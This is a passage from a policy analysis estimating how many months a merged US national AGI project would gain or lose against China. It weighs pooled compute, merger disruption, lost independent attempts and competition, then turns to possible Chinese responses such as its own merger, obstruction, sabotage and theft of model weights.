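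Doubling everything probably wouldn't double the speed, though. Experiments overlap, and more chips do little to shorten a series of steps that must be done in order. Berg and Ho point out that a large increase in scale usually requires intermediate experiments and "derisking runs", and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. The need to do some steps in order is the main reason to use an exponent lower than 0.53.

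*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is high, a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is near zero, the scarcer one limits progress, however much the company has of the other. In the paper's baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. An alternative model, which accounts for experiments growing along with frontier models, puts σ at about zero. The paper describes its data on research compute and wages as limited, so the conflict between the two results remains unresolved.

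If σ is near zero and chips are the scarce input, having 3.5 times as many could speed up research almost 3.5 times. If researchers are scarce instead, the extra chips would help very little, although a merger would also bring in more researchers. As AI systems take over more of the research, human researchers should become less of a limit and chips more of one. The exponent on compute could then rise as AGI approaches, making pooling worth more in the last months of the race than it is today.

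Later work mostly clarifies the question without answering it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers, and treats each as a possible bottleneck alongside human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model, while acknowledging that a shortage of it could hold back progress, so it offers little help in choosing *a*.

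*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, assumes that compute has diminishing returns. Its forecast date depends most on how fast automation spreads and how quickly software improvements get harder to find, while the other parameters have modest effects. However, this result is about when automation would arrive under existing trends, not what would happen if one project's compute suddenly tripled.

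People inside the companies talk as if compute were the main limit. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that finding enough of it was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". But Brown's job is to buy compute, and Anthropic needs it for customers as well as for research, so his remark is only weak evidence that compute limits the speed of research.

Taken together, this work suggests that 0.18 is cautious and that 0.32 could still be too low. The estimates so far compare as follows:

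| Method | Assumptions | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Head start, compute only | Compute grows 4x a year | 11 |
| Head start, effective compute | Compute 4x, algorithms 3x | 6 |
| Gap with China | Tenfold advantage gives 7 months | 4 |
| Faster research, a = 0.18 | AGI 24 months away | 5 |
| Faster research, a = 0.32 | AGI 24 months away | 8 |

The later calculations use **six months** for the head start. For faster research they use speed factors of **1.25** and **1.5**.

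### New money is a separate question

Many supporters of a national project, including Aschenbrenner, also expect the government to spend a great deal. The government could do that without a merger by subsidising several companies, so estimates of the gain from pooling should exclude the effect of this spending.

Berg and Ho published the best-known estimate of how large a training run a unified US project could complete in July 2025. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP and the Apollo programme 0.8%, shares that would now equal about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. If it ran all of its chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, it could complete a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.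 That is roughly 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the trend in training runs.

They examined electricity supply more closely than any other obstacle. They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and concluded that planned gas plants and emergency federal powers could meet that need by the end of 2027. They also assumed political support and an adequate supply of chips, but acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips and that a project buying so many would push up prices.

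Most of the acceleration came from putting the whole country's chips into one training run, rather than from extra money. Berg and Ho found that $244 billion a year was about what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. With computing power growing fourfold each year, a two-year gain requires 16 times as much. They estimate that combining private resources alone would provide four or five times as much, or about one of the two years. The rest would have to come largely from chips that the leading AI labs do not use.

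Private spending has since passed the level they imagined. In May 2026, Epoch expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion that year, or about 3% of US GDP. That is about four times the Apollo figure, although Epoch's figure covers every use of AI and every country. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI's planned compute spending over several years rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July.

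An extra $244 billion a year from the government would now increase worldwide investment by about a quarter. If that gave the unified project a quarter more compute, the project would gain about one month under the head-start formula. The gain could be larger if the project outbid other buyers for chips, or smaller if the money mostly raised chip prices.

The government could gain more by taking over existing compute. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project put the American share of advanced chips at about 75% in 2024. That implies about 12 million in the United States, seven times what OpenAI had. Requisitioning all of them would gain about nine months under the effective-compute formula. But it would also shut down cloud services, recommendation systems and every other American use of those chips, which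 goes far beyond merging AI companies.

### The market is already concentrating compute

The gain from a merger also depends on what would happen without one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. In a hypothetical from Epoch, the two companies have 20% of the world's AI compute today and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

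In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the same trend to be slower, with the two or three largest developers each holding 15 to 20% of world compute by the end of 2027. Dean also expected the leading company to shift its compute towards research, leaving only about 20% for outside customers. If both forecasts are roughly right, the leading company will get much of the benefit of pooling without a merger.

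If OpenAI and Anthropic each held 40% of the world's compute, merging would only double the compute either one had. At today's twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, that doubling would gain them a little over three months.

But compute would probably be growing more slowly by then. Once the two companies used most of the world's chips, they could expand only as fast as the industry could make more. Epoch calculates that continued fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If compute only doubled each year and algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and doubling a project's compute would gain it between four and five months. Because of this slower growth, the months gained from a merger would shrink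 less than the pooling factor, m.

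## What merging the projects would cost in time

A merger takes months to carry out, and the resulting organisation may make decisions more slowly than the companies did. It also replaces several attempts at AGI with one. On plausible assumptions, these effects could cancel most or all of the four to eight months that pooled compute might gain. The closer AGI is when the merger begins, the less time there is to make up for them.

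### Disruption during the merger

While companies merge, staff wait to learn who their managers are, move to new sites and rewrite code for unfamiliar chips. Suppose this lasts *d* months, during which the project advances at a fraction *f* of the leading company's normal speed, and that afterwards it advances at *s* times that speed. If AGI was D months away at the start, the project does f × d months' worth of work during the merger and the rest at the higher speed. AGI then arrives after T months:

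**T = d + (D − f × d)/s**

The merger saves time only if T is less than D. Setting the two equal gives the break-even distance, at which the merger gains nothing:

**D = d(s − f)/(s − 1)**

Nobody has measured d or f for a merger of frontier AI companies. The calculations here assume six months at half speed. The break-even distance is then 12 months if s is 1.5 and 18 months if s is 1.25.

| Months to AGI when the merger begins | Months gained, s = 1.25 | Months gained, s = 1.5 |
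|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| 12 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 18 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

Without the disruption, a project two years from AGI would gain about five months at the lower speed and eight at the higher. The disruption reduces either gain by about four months, because the project does three months less work than usual while it merges and its speedup starts six months late. Under the head-start formula, which treats pooling as a single jump of six months, the disruption reduces the gain to three months, provided AGI is at least nine months away.

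The break-even distance is proportional to the length of the merger, so a year-long merger would break even only if AGI were two or three years away. Keeping people productive during the merger shortens that distance. If they work at 80% of normal speed during a six-month merger, it falls to about 8 months for s = 1.5 and 11 for s = 1.25. But even with no loss of speed, a six-month merger cannot help a project that is less than six months from AGI.

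A government is most likely to order a merger once it believes AGI is close, and by then the merger may come too late to help. The government also won't know D when it decides. It could limit the disruption by leaving the leading company's team and main training run alone and giving them the other companies' chips first, which would keep f close to 1. For those first months, though, the companies would be pooling compute more than merging.

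Evidence on how mergers affect researchers is better for the drug industry than for AI. *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) used European patent records to follow thousands of inventors through more than 500 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. An acquisition made inventors 7 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting and 12 to 19 points more likely to move to another firm. Those who moved produced about 30% fewer patents over the next three years. Highly productive inventors normally keep patenting for longer than their colleagues, but after an acquisition that difference largely disappeared.

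Departures could do more harm after a national merger than after a drug company merger. A chemist who leaves a merged drug company can join a competitor, but if every American frontier company had merged, anyone who left would be lost to American frontier work. Having nowhere else to go might also persuade people to stay. Those who stayed could become less productive if they lost rank. *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* proposes that productivity falls most among inventors who lose the most status in the combined firm, and a merger of five companies would leave four heads of research without their old jobs.

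However, the drug studies may overstate the harm. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) notes that most earlier research found a loss of productivity after mergers, but that other factors could both make a firm a takeover target and drive its inventors away. If so, those losses would have happened without the merger.

The closest precedent in AI is Google's merger of its in-house lab, Google Brain, with DeepMind, the London company it had bought nine years earlier. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Google DeepMind (2023) announced it on 20 April and promised faster progress, and Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* quotes simpler decision-making as one of the aims. According to The Next Web,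 the first joint task was to build a series of multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text.

Exactly a year later, Google announced that it would consolidate the teams still building AI models in separate divisions (Silicon UK, *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams*, 2024). Reorganisation therefore lasted at least a year, even though both labs already had the same owner. The merged lab still produced Gemini 3 Pro, which took first place on Epoch's index in November 2025, two years and seven months after the merger. Nobody knows how the two labs would have done separately, so the case is better evidence about d than about f or s. Companies with different owners and different chips would probably take longer than Google's labs, so six months is an optimistic assumption.

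### Slower decisions afterwards

Poorer management would erase the unified project's speed advantage if it slowed the project by 20% when s is 1.25, or by a third when s is 1.5. These are small margins for an organisation several times the size of any of its predecessors.

Ornaghi and Cassi found that even inventors who stayed after an acquisition produced about 11% fewer patents than comparable inventors elsewhere, and the gap was slightly wider after five years than after three. If a unified project permanently lost 11% of its speed after six months of disruption, with AGI two years away at the start, the gain at s = 1.5 would shrink from four months to a little over two, and the small gain at s = 1.25 would become a loss of about one month. This is only an illustration, because patents are a crude measure of research speed. Good integration might reduce the loss, since inventors who worked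 with the acquiring firm's staff had only a small and temporary decline, though they had been more productive to begin with.

A government would probably add approvals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a board with legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models, and checkpoints where staff must make a positive case for safety before continuing. It also recommends reporting to the leadership every time effective compute grows by a set amount, and notes that OpenAI tests its models at every doubling. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it doubles about 3.6 times a year. A board that stopped work for two weeks at each doubling would take up about seven weeks a year, or 14% of the project's time.

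That is a hypothetical worst case, because experiments could continue while the board deliberated. The delay might also be worthwhile, since the approvals are meant to prevent a catastrophe. The government could require the same checks of several separate companies, in which case merging would not be the cause of the delay.

Management quality is harder to regulate. One critic of Forethought's note on a single Western project argued that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, which ideas to drop and how to debug a failing training run. The critic said a badly run organisation could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget, and that a single national project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competing companies. Hadshar and Davidson's side replied that the note already listed bureaucracy and reduced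 innovation as possible drawbacks. They tentatively agreed that centralising was more likely to slow the United States down than speed it up, but said they might change their minds if the central project had far more compute.

The pooling factor of about 3.5 is large, but on the assumed values of s, a management loss of between a fifth and a third would cancel its effect on research speed. The government could put the best-run company in charge of the others, but it would first have to identify that company. The top place on Epoch's index has typically changed hands after about seven weeks, so today's leader may not be the best choice for the next two years.

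### Losing independent attempts

If several US companies try to build AGI, the US lead depends on when the first one succeeds. Only one of them needs to be lucky for AGI to arrive early, even if no company is especially good. A merger would leave a single attempt, so bad luck on that project would delay the US as a whole.

Suppose four companies each expect to reach AGI in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months, so each has about a two-in-three chance of arriving between 18 and 30 months. If their arrival times are independent and normally distributed, the first of the four arrives, on average, about 1.03 standard deviations before the mean, at about 18 months. A unified project no better than the average company would arrive at 24 months, so merging would have to save about six months just to match the first of the four.

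Real companies are not independent. If AGI turns out to need a type of computing hardware that nobody has yet, all four will be late together. The correlation ρ measures how much of the variation they share, and the expected loss from merging is:

**months lost = k × σ × √(1 − ρ)**

Here σ is the standard deviation, and k depends on the number of projects: 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.16 for five. At a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the variance is specific to each company, so the loss from merging four companies falls by half, to about three months.

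| Projects merged | Months lost, independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The true correlation is probably high, because American AI companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many of the possible approaches to a problem in science are public knowledge, though this is less true in applied research.

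The gap between the top two US projects gives a rough check. With four equally good projects, the first should beat the second by about 0.73 times the unshared part of the standard deviation. If the gap is two months, that part is about 2.7 months, and the first project should beat the average by about 2.8 months. This is close to the result for a correlation of 0.75, so the later calculations use **three months** for lost variety.

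The three-month estimate could be too low if AGI needs a new idea that only one company finds, because the gaps between today's similar models would then be a poor guide to the gaps when AGI arrives. It could be too high if the unified project adopted the leading company's methods, since it would start with some of the eventual winner's advantage.

### Running parallel teams inside one project

A unified project could keep most of the variety by having several teams work separately, but it would have to divide its chips among them instead of using them all for one large effort. If the project had 3.5 times the compute of the largest company, four equal teams would each have slightly less than that company had by itself. Two equal teams would each have 1.75 times as much as the company.

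A merged project could first try many ideas with a little compute each, then concentrate its compute on the best. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out when this approach is worthwhile in a 1961 paper. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts his example, the development of a fighter aircraft. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which needs another 50 months and $100 million.

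With one prototype, the expected time to completion is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36%, so the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype also lowers the expected total cost from $90 million to $88 million, because it makes the expensive path less likely.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying one design at a time and starting again if the prototype is poor. Up to three attempts in sequence would cost only $80.4 million but take 65.7 months. That would suit a buyer who can wait, but parallel work looks better in a race with China, where months matter more than money.

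*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel work most strongly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI research often meets these conditions in small experiments but not in the largest training runs. In Nelson's model, one buyer, the Air Force, pays for every prototype. The model therefore supports running parallel teams, but gives no reason to prefer separate companies over one well-organised project.

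The Manhattan Project shows that a single command can pursue several methods at once. American authorities at first backed five ways of producing material for a bomb, and four of them reached production, according to Scherer. The favourites changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was among the most promising methods, but the government cancelled its production plant in November 1942.

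The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, came to depend on each other, though nobody had planned it. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb, 1942-1944* explains that the K-25 plant, which forced gas through a porous barrier, was supposed to supply most of the enriched uranium. Engineers struggled to make the barrier, so in the summer of 1943 they reduced K-25's role to preparing material for Y-12, which separated uranium with magnets. The success of both plants remained in doubt well into 1944, and the Army added a third, S-50, as a backup. Together, the three plants produced just enough enriched uranium for the one uranium bomb of the war. Three competing companies might each have failed, but a single command could feed one plant's partly enriched uranium into the next. AI teams can share research findings in a similar way, but they can't as easily combine two half-trained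 models into a finished one.

The Manhattan Project gives no evidence about disruption, though, because it mostly built new plants and did not have to merge five competing companies. Governments also don't always keep parallel projects going. C. J. Hitch of RAND described how American aircraft procurement had changed in a comment printed with Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Before the Second World War, companies built competing prototypes with their own money. By the early 1960s, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings because it considered a second model too expensive to develop. Partly because the chosen company then had no competitor, the Air Force supervised it more closely. Only very important programmes had two designs, as with the Atlas and Titan missiles.

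An AGI project would surely count as very important, but a second frontier training run would be extremely expensive, and the scale argument for merging favours a single run. A unified project would therefore probably use parallel teams for early research but keep one main training effort, recovering some but not all of the three months.

Rival teams can also do harm when nobody can settle disputes between them. The Soviet lunar programme had competing design bureaus, led by powerful engineers who drew on the same state budget. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the bureaus built hardware before the leadership decided which craft would fly, which made it harder to settle on a single plan. Sergei Korolev's bureau built the N-1 Moon rocket. Valentin Glushko, whose engines had lost the competition for the N-1, allied his engine-design organisation with Vladimir Chelomei's competing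 bureau. In 1967 they won approval for a rival rocket, the UR-700, which the government cancelled soon afterwards.

All four launches of the Soviet N-1 Moon rocket failed between February 1969 and November 1972, while Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969. But Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* also blames a late start and a lack of money. The Soviet leadership did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did, and engineers skipped ground tests of the N-1's first stage to save money and time. American AI companies raise their own money and can drop a failed idea without asking a ministry. The Soviet case is therefore a better warning about feuds inside a unified project than about competition between today's companies.

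### Competition as a source of speed

Competition may also make every company work faster than it would alone. Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces profits the monopolist already earns. If its old product earns $10 billion a year and a new one would earn $15 billion, inventing the new one adds only $5 billion a year. A newcomer with no old product would gain the full $15 billion, so it has more reason to hurry.

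A government project racing China would not protect its old products in this way, and it would still have a foreign rival. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) describes a reply to Arrow by the economists Gilbert and Newbery, who argue that a dominant firm may have the strongest reason to innovate if a competitor would otherwise make the discovery and take its market. Whether that would motivate a unified project depends on how close its staff think China is, since a rival seven months behind would motivate them less than one two months behind.

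*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) offers evidence that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the competitors are. It compared patents and profit margins at 311 firms listed in London, across 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The paper's explanation is that firms level with each other innovate to escape competition, while firms far behind give up because the reward for catching up is too small. American AI companies are nearly level, so on this theory a merger would remove the kind of competition that most encourages innovation. But profit margins in British industry are weak evidence about a state-led race, and the paper doesn't estimate a delay in months.

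Most studies of actual mergers point the same way. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that patenting and research spending fell substantially after drug companies in Europe merged. Haucap and Stiebale put the fall in patenting over four years at more than 40% for the merged firms and 25% for their competitors. The fall was concentrated in fields where both merging firms had held patents. AI companies overlap in almost everything they do, so merging them would be especially likely to reduce innovation.

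However, a drug company may cancel one of two similar medicines to protect its profits, a motive that a national project would not have. Cancelling a duplicate also reduces the number of patents without necessarily delaying the first success. The hard-disk industry is one exception to the pattern. When it shrank from five firms to three, one study that Haucap and Stiebale review found more innovation at some of the firms and mixed results at others. Three competitors remained, though, so the case is weak evidence about reducing a field to one.

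### The case that competitors waste time

The strongest economic argument for merging is that competitors repeat each other's work. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that some duplication is useful when success is uncertain, but that competing firms may do too much of it. Duplication mainly wastes money, but it also slows research when chips are scarce, because chips used to repeat a competitor's experiment can't be used at the same time for a new one.

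Secrecy makes this worse. Arrow thought researchers should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results arrive, using everything anyone has learned. That requires projects to share information freely, but competing companies have good reason to keep their results secret. A merger would remove this barrier, though government secrecy rules might create new ones.

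Adding the saving from less duplication to the gain from pooled compute would count the saving twice, because the speed factor, s, is already based on the unified project using its extra chips well. If the companies kept repeating each other's experiments after merging, s would be lower than assumed.

The more the companies' experiments overlap, the more compute a merger would free and the fewer independent attempts it would lose. The short gap between the US companies and the steady leakage of ideas suggest that their work is fairly similar, but outsiders cannot see the unpublished research, where the differences would be greatest.

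## How China could respond: its own merger, obstruction and theft

China could respond to an American merger by merging its own AI companies, obstructing the American project or trying harder to steal from it. On the assumptions below, a Chinese merger would gain China about two months, and Beijing might order one whatever the United States did. Theft could matter more, because one stolen model could erase most of the US lead. But it is unclear whether a single American project would be easier or harder to steal from.

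### Why two mergers can help China

In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Many companies divide up the chips in each country, so the five-to-one national ratio doesn't apply to individual projects. The forecasters expected the leading US company to have 15 to 20% of the world total in 2026 and 2027. They put DeepSeek at barely 1% and imagined a Chinese national effort with 10%, or two thirds of China's chips. The table adds a US project that pools two thirds of American chips.

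| Who merges | Leading US project | Leading Chinese project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 to 20% | 1% | At least 15 to 1 |
| Only China | 15 to 20% | 10% | 1.5 or 2 to 1 |
| Only the United States | 50% | 1% | 50 to 1 |
| Both | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

If both countries merge, the American advantage falls from 15 to 1 to 5 to 1, even though neither country has gained or lost a chip. China's chips are more scattered to begin with, so pooling multiplies its leading project's compute by ten and America's by only 3.3. In general:

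**new ratio = old ratio × US pooling factor ÷ Chinese pooling factor**

By the same figures, an American merger would increase the US advantage if China is going to merge anyway. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts concentrating its chips in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027, while American companies stay separate. The American advantage is then at most two to one, and a US merger would raise it to five to one. But a US merger would reduce the advantage if China merged only in response.

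### China's compute in 2026

The 15-to-1 ratio is probably too high, because DeepSeek isn't the Chinese company with the most compute. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for this year (Bloomberg, *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push*, 2026). DeepSeek's first round of outside funding raised a tenth of that (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026).

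ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the national total by adding up every source of chips:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental from data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
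| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Smuggling and foreign rental are the least certain items. A companion article by ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much work China's AI systems do and how many chips that would take. This only weakly supports the total, because the article assumes that just 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. If only 10% were, the total would be 5.6 million.

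A better check is Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs data to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China. ChinaTalk's total gives a similar share when rented chips are excluded, at about 1.8 million, or 9% of the 20 million it assumes for the world.

The split between Chinese companies is harder to find because Epoch AI's data on chip owners put all mainland Chinese buyers in one category. If the largest Chinese project uses an eighth of the national total, it has 350,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI, with about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, would have five times as many. A Chinese national project with two thirds of the country's compute would have 1.87 million, slightly more than OpenAI. If the five largest American developers merged too, their 6.13 million would be 3.3 times the Chinese project's total.

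On these numbers, if both countries merged their projects, the American advantage would still narrow, from 5 times China's compute to 3.3 times, but by much less than the AI Futures Project's shares imply. The result also depends on the assumed eighth. If the largest Chinese project already had more than about 530,000 H100-equivalents, the two mergers would widen the American advantage, because China would have less compute left to pool.

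### How much of it China could pool

China could lose its rented chips in a confrontation. They are in foreign data centres, mainly in South-East Asia, and many are American designs. Without them, two thirds of China's compute would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and a merged American project would have five times as much. As of May, US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The House had passed a bill to close that gap, but the Senate had not.

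The chips inside China are also hard to combine into one training cluster. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) explains that processors from different Chinese makers use different software, communication systems and number formats. A national project could still use the mismatched chips for experiments and running models, and save a large uniform cluster of Huawei chips for the main training run.

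Chinese companies can already train models on a large scale with domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The model performs below the leading systems. He also estimates that it takes three to five of Huawei's latest chips to match one Nvidia GB300 for running models, but eight to ten for frontier training. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore probably overstates the training capacity of China's domestic chips.

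New supply won't quickly make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. China would need about 21 sites of the present size to match the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes for it in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

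A Chinese merger would therefore be most threatening if it came soon, while existing stocks still made up much of what each side had. The balance could change again in the 2030s, when the AI Futures Project thinks China may be making large numbers of its own chips. It says that slower AI progress would leave China in a strong position.

### What a Chinese merger would gain

The head-start formula for American pooling also applies to China. Pooling would raise compute from 350,000 to 1.87 million H100-equivalents, a pooling factor of 5.3. If China's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as assumed for the United States, this would save about eight months. It would save more if China's compute were growing more slowly.

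Merging would slow China down too. The estimates for a US merger were three months lost to disruption and three to the loss of independent attempts. If China lost the same six months, its net gain from merging would be two months.

China might lose less from a merger, because a project that is behind can copy whichever approach worked for the leader and so needs fewer independent attempts of its own. If having fewer attempts did not slow China at all, the net gain from merging would be five months.

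However, a project that took two thirds of the country's chips would have to take them from cloud services, recommendation systems and the police as well as from AI developers. The American merger considered here involves only the developers. If a Chinese merger of developers alone had a pooling factor of 2.7, the gross gain would be about five months, and the merger's drawbacks would cancel it. The later calculations use **two months** for a Chinese merger, with zero and five as alternatives.

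### Would Beijing respond at all?

An American merger is responsible for a Chinese one only if China would otherwise have stayed divided. Let r₁ be the chance that China merges its projects if the United States does, and r₀ the chance that it does so anyway. The expected gain to China is then:

**(r₁ − r₀) × gain from a Chinese merger**

If a US merger raises the chance that China merges its own projects from 30% to 60%, and merging would speed China up by two months, then the US merger speeds China up by only 0.6 months on average. If China is certain to merge either way, the US merger has no such effect.

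On one reading of Chinese policy, Beijing isn't racing to AGI and might not answer an American merger with its own. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots and cars. Few of them talk about AGI as a turning point; exceptions include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in science, manufacturing, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI" a target industry.

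China's chip policy is better evidence of how it views the AGI race than slogans are. After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought getting there first would be decisive, would probably have bought every H200 it could get. The limits make more sense for a government planning over a decade.

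The other reading is that Beijing intends to lead and will concentrate its resources when it sees the need. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter controls on them, so it has an interest in promoting this reading. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further, suggesting that Chinese infrastructure plans worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices, could be a first step towards a nationally coordinated project. But large infrastructure spending would also fit a policy of wide adoption, so it does little to show which reading is right.

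DeepSeek doesn't fit either reading neatly. Liang has told investors that he is pursuing AGI, and the company's backers include a state AI investment fund, but it has also raised money from private investors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses what seem to be leaked minutes of his meeting with them, which Bloomberg has not verified. In the minutes, Liang says that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies, and that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk warns against taking the last remark literally. If the minutes are genuine, China was still spreading its best domestic chips across several companies in mid-2026, and its most AGI-minded developer did not get priority.

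A merged US project with the declared aim of beating China to AGI could help start a rival Chinese effort, if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are right. In *Against racing to AGI*, they doubt that an AGI race is under way and argue that what one country does affects whether the other races. They reject the view that both countries must race, which they illustrate with a simple game. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so China would race with or without a US merger, and r₁ would be close to r₀.

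Beijing could also respond in ways that are less disruptive than merging rival companies. For example, it could lift its limits on H200 imports or give its leading company priority access to Huawei's chips. Either could speed up the leading Chinese project.

### Obstruction

Most of the world's best AI chips come from Taiwan, so Chinese pressure on the island could slow American AI. If the blockade that Forethought mentions stopped all new chips for a year while algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow threefold instead of twelvefold, which would set an American project back almost seven months.

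China would suffer as well. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. Chinese AI companies also depend on Taiwanese-made chips that they smuggle or rent. Both countries would slow down, so the US lead might not shrink at all.

A blockade of Taiwan would hurt separate American companies as much as a unified project, so it counts against merging only if merging makes it more likely. If a merger made a year-long blockade five percentage points more likely, the expected American delay would be about a third of a month. The danger of war would be far more serious than the delay.

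Sabotage, by contrast, could delay the US more if it had a unified project, because no American competitor could take over. Suppose sabotage stops the leading company for six months. If the next company is two months behind, the US reaches AGI only two months late. The same attack on a unified project would delay it by six months. Spreading the project across several well-separated sites would reduce this risk, but a shared fault or a compromised supplier could still affect them all. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components, some of which could be used for spying or sabotage, and that moving production home would take years.

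In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on sabotage. They argued that a state which saw a rival close to dominance through AI would disable the rival's project before it succeeded. Because each side can expect this, neither should make an open bid for dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this theory, a unified American project would be the kind of bid that invites an attack, and extra speed would only bring the attack forward.

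Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the same incentive as a danger. If states believe AGI brings domination, they have a reason to start a preventive war, especially when the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI against them. The two philosophers also question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. If China's leaders shared that doubt, they would have less reason to risk a war over AGI.

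This kind of deterrence also requires each side to know how close the other is to AGI, which is hard when much of the progress is software inside a secure building. A merger would make the American effort more conspicuous without making its progress easier to judge. China might then attack too early, out of suspicion, or too late to make a difference.

### How theft changes the expected lead

If China steals the weights of the first American AGI, its own progress until then hardly matters. Let p be the chance of such a theft and x₀ the lead that remains afterwards, in months. The expected lead is:

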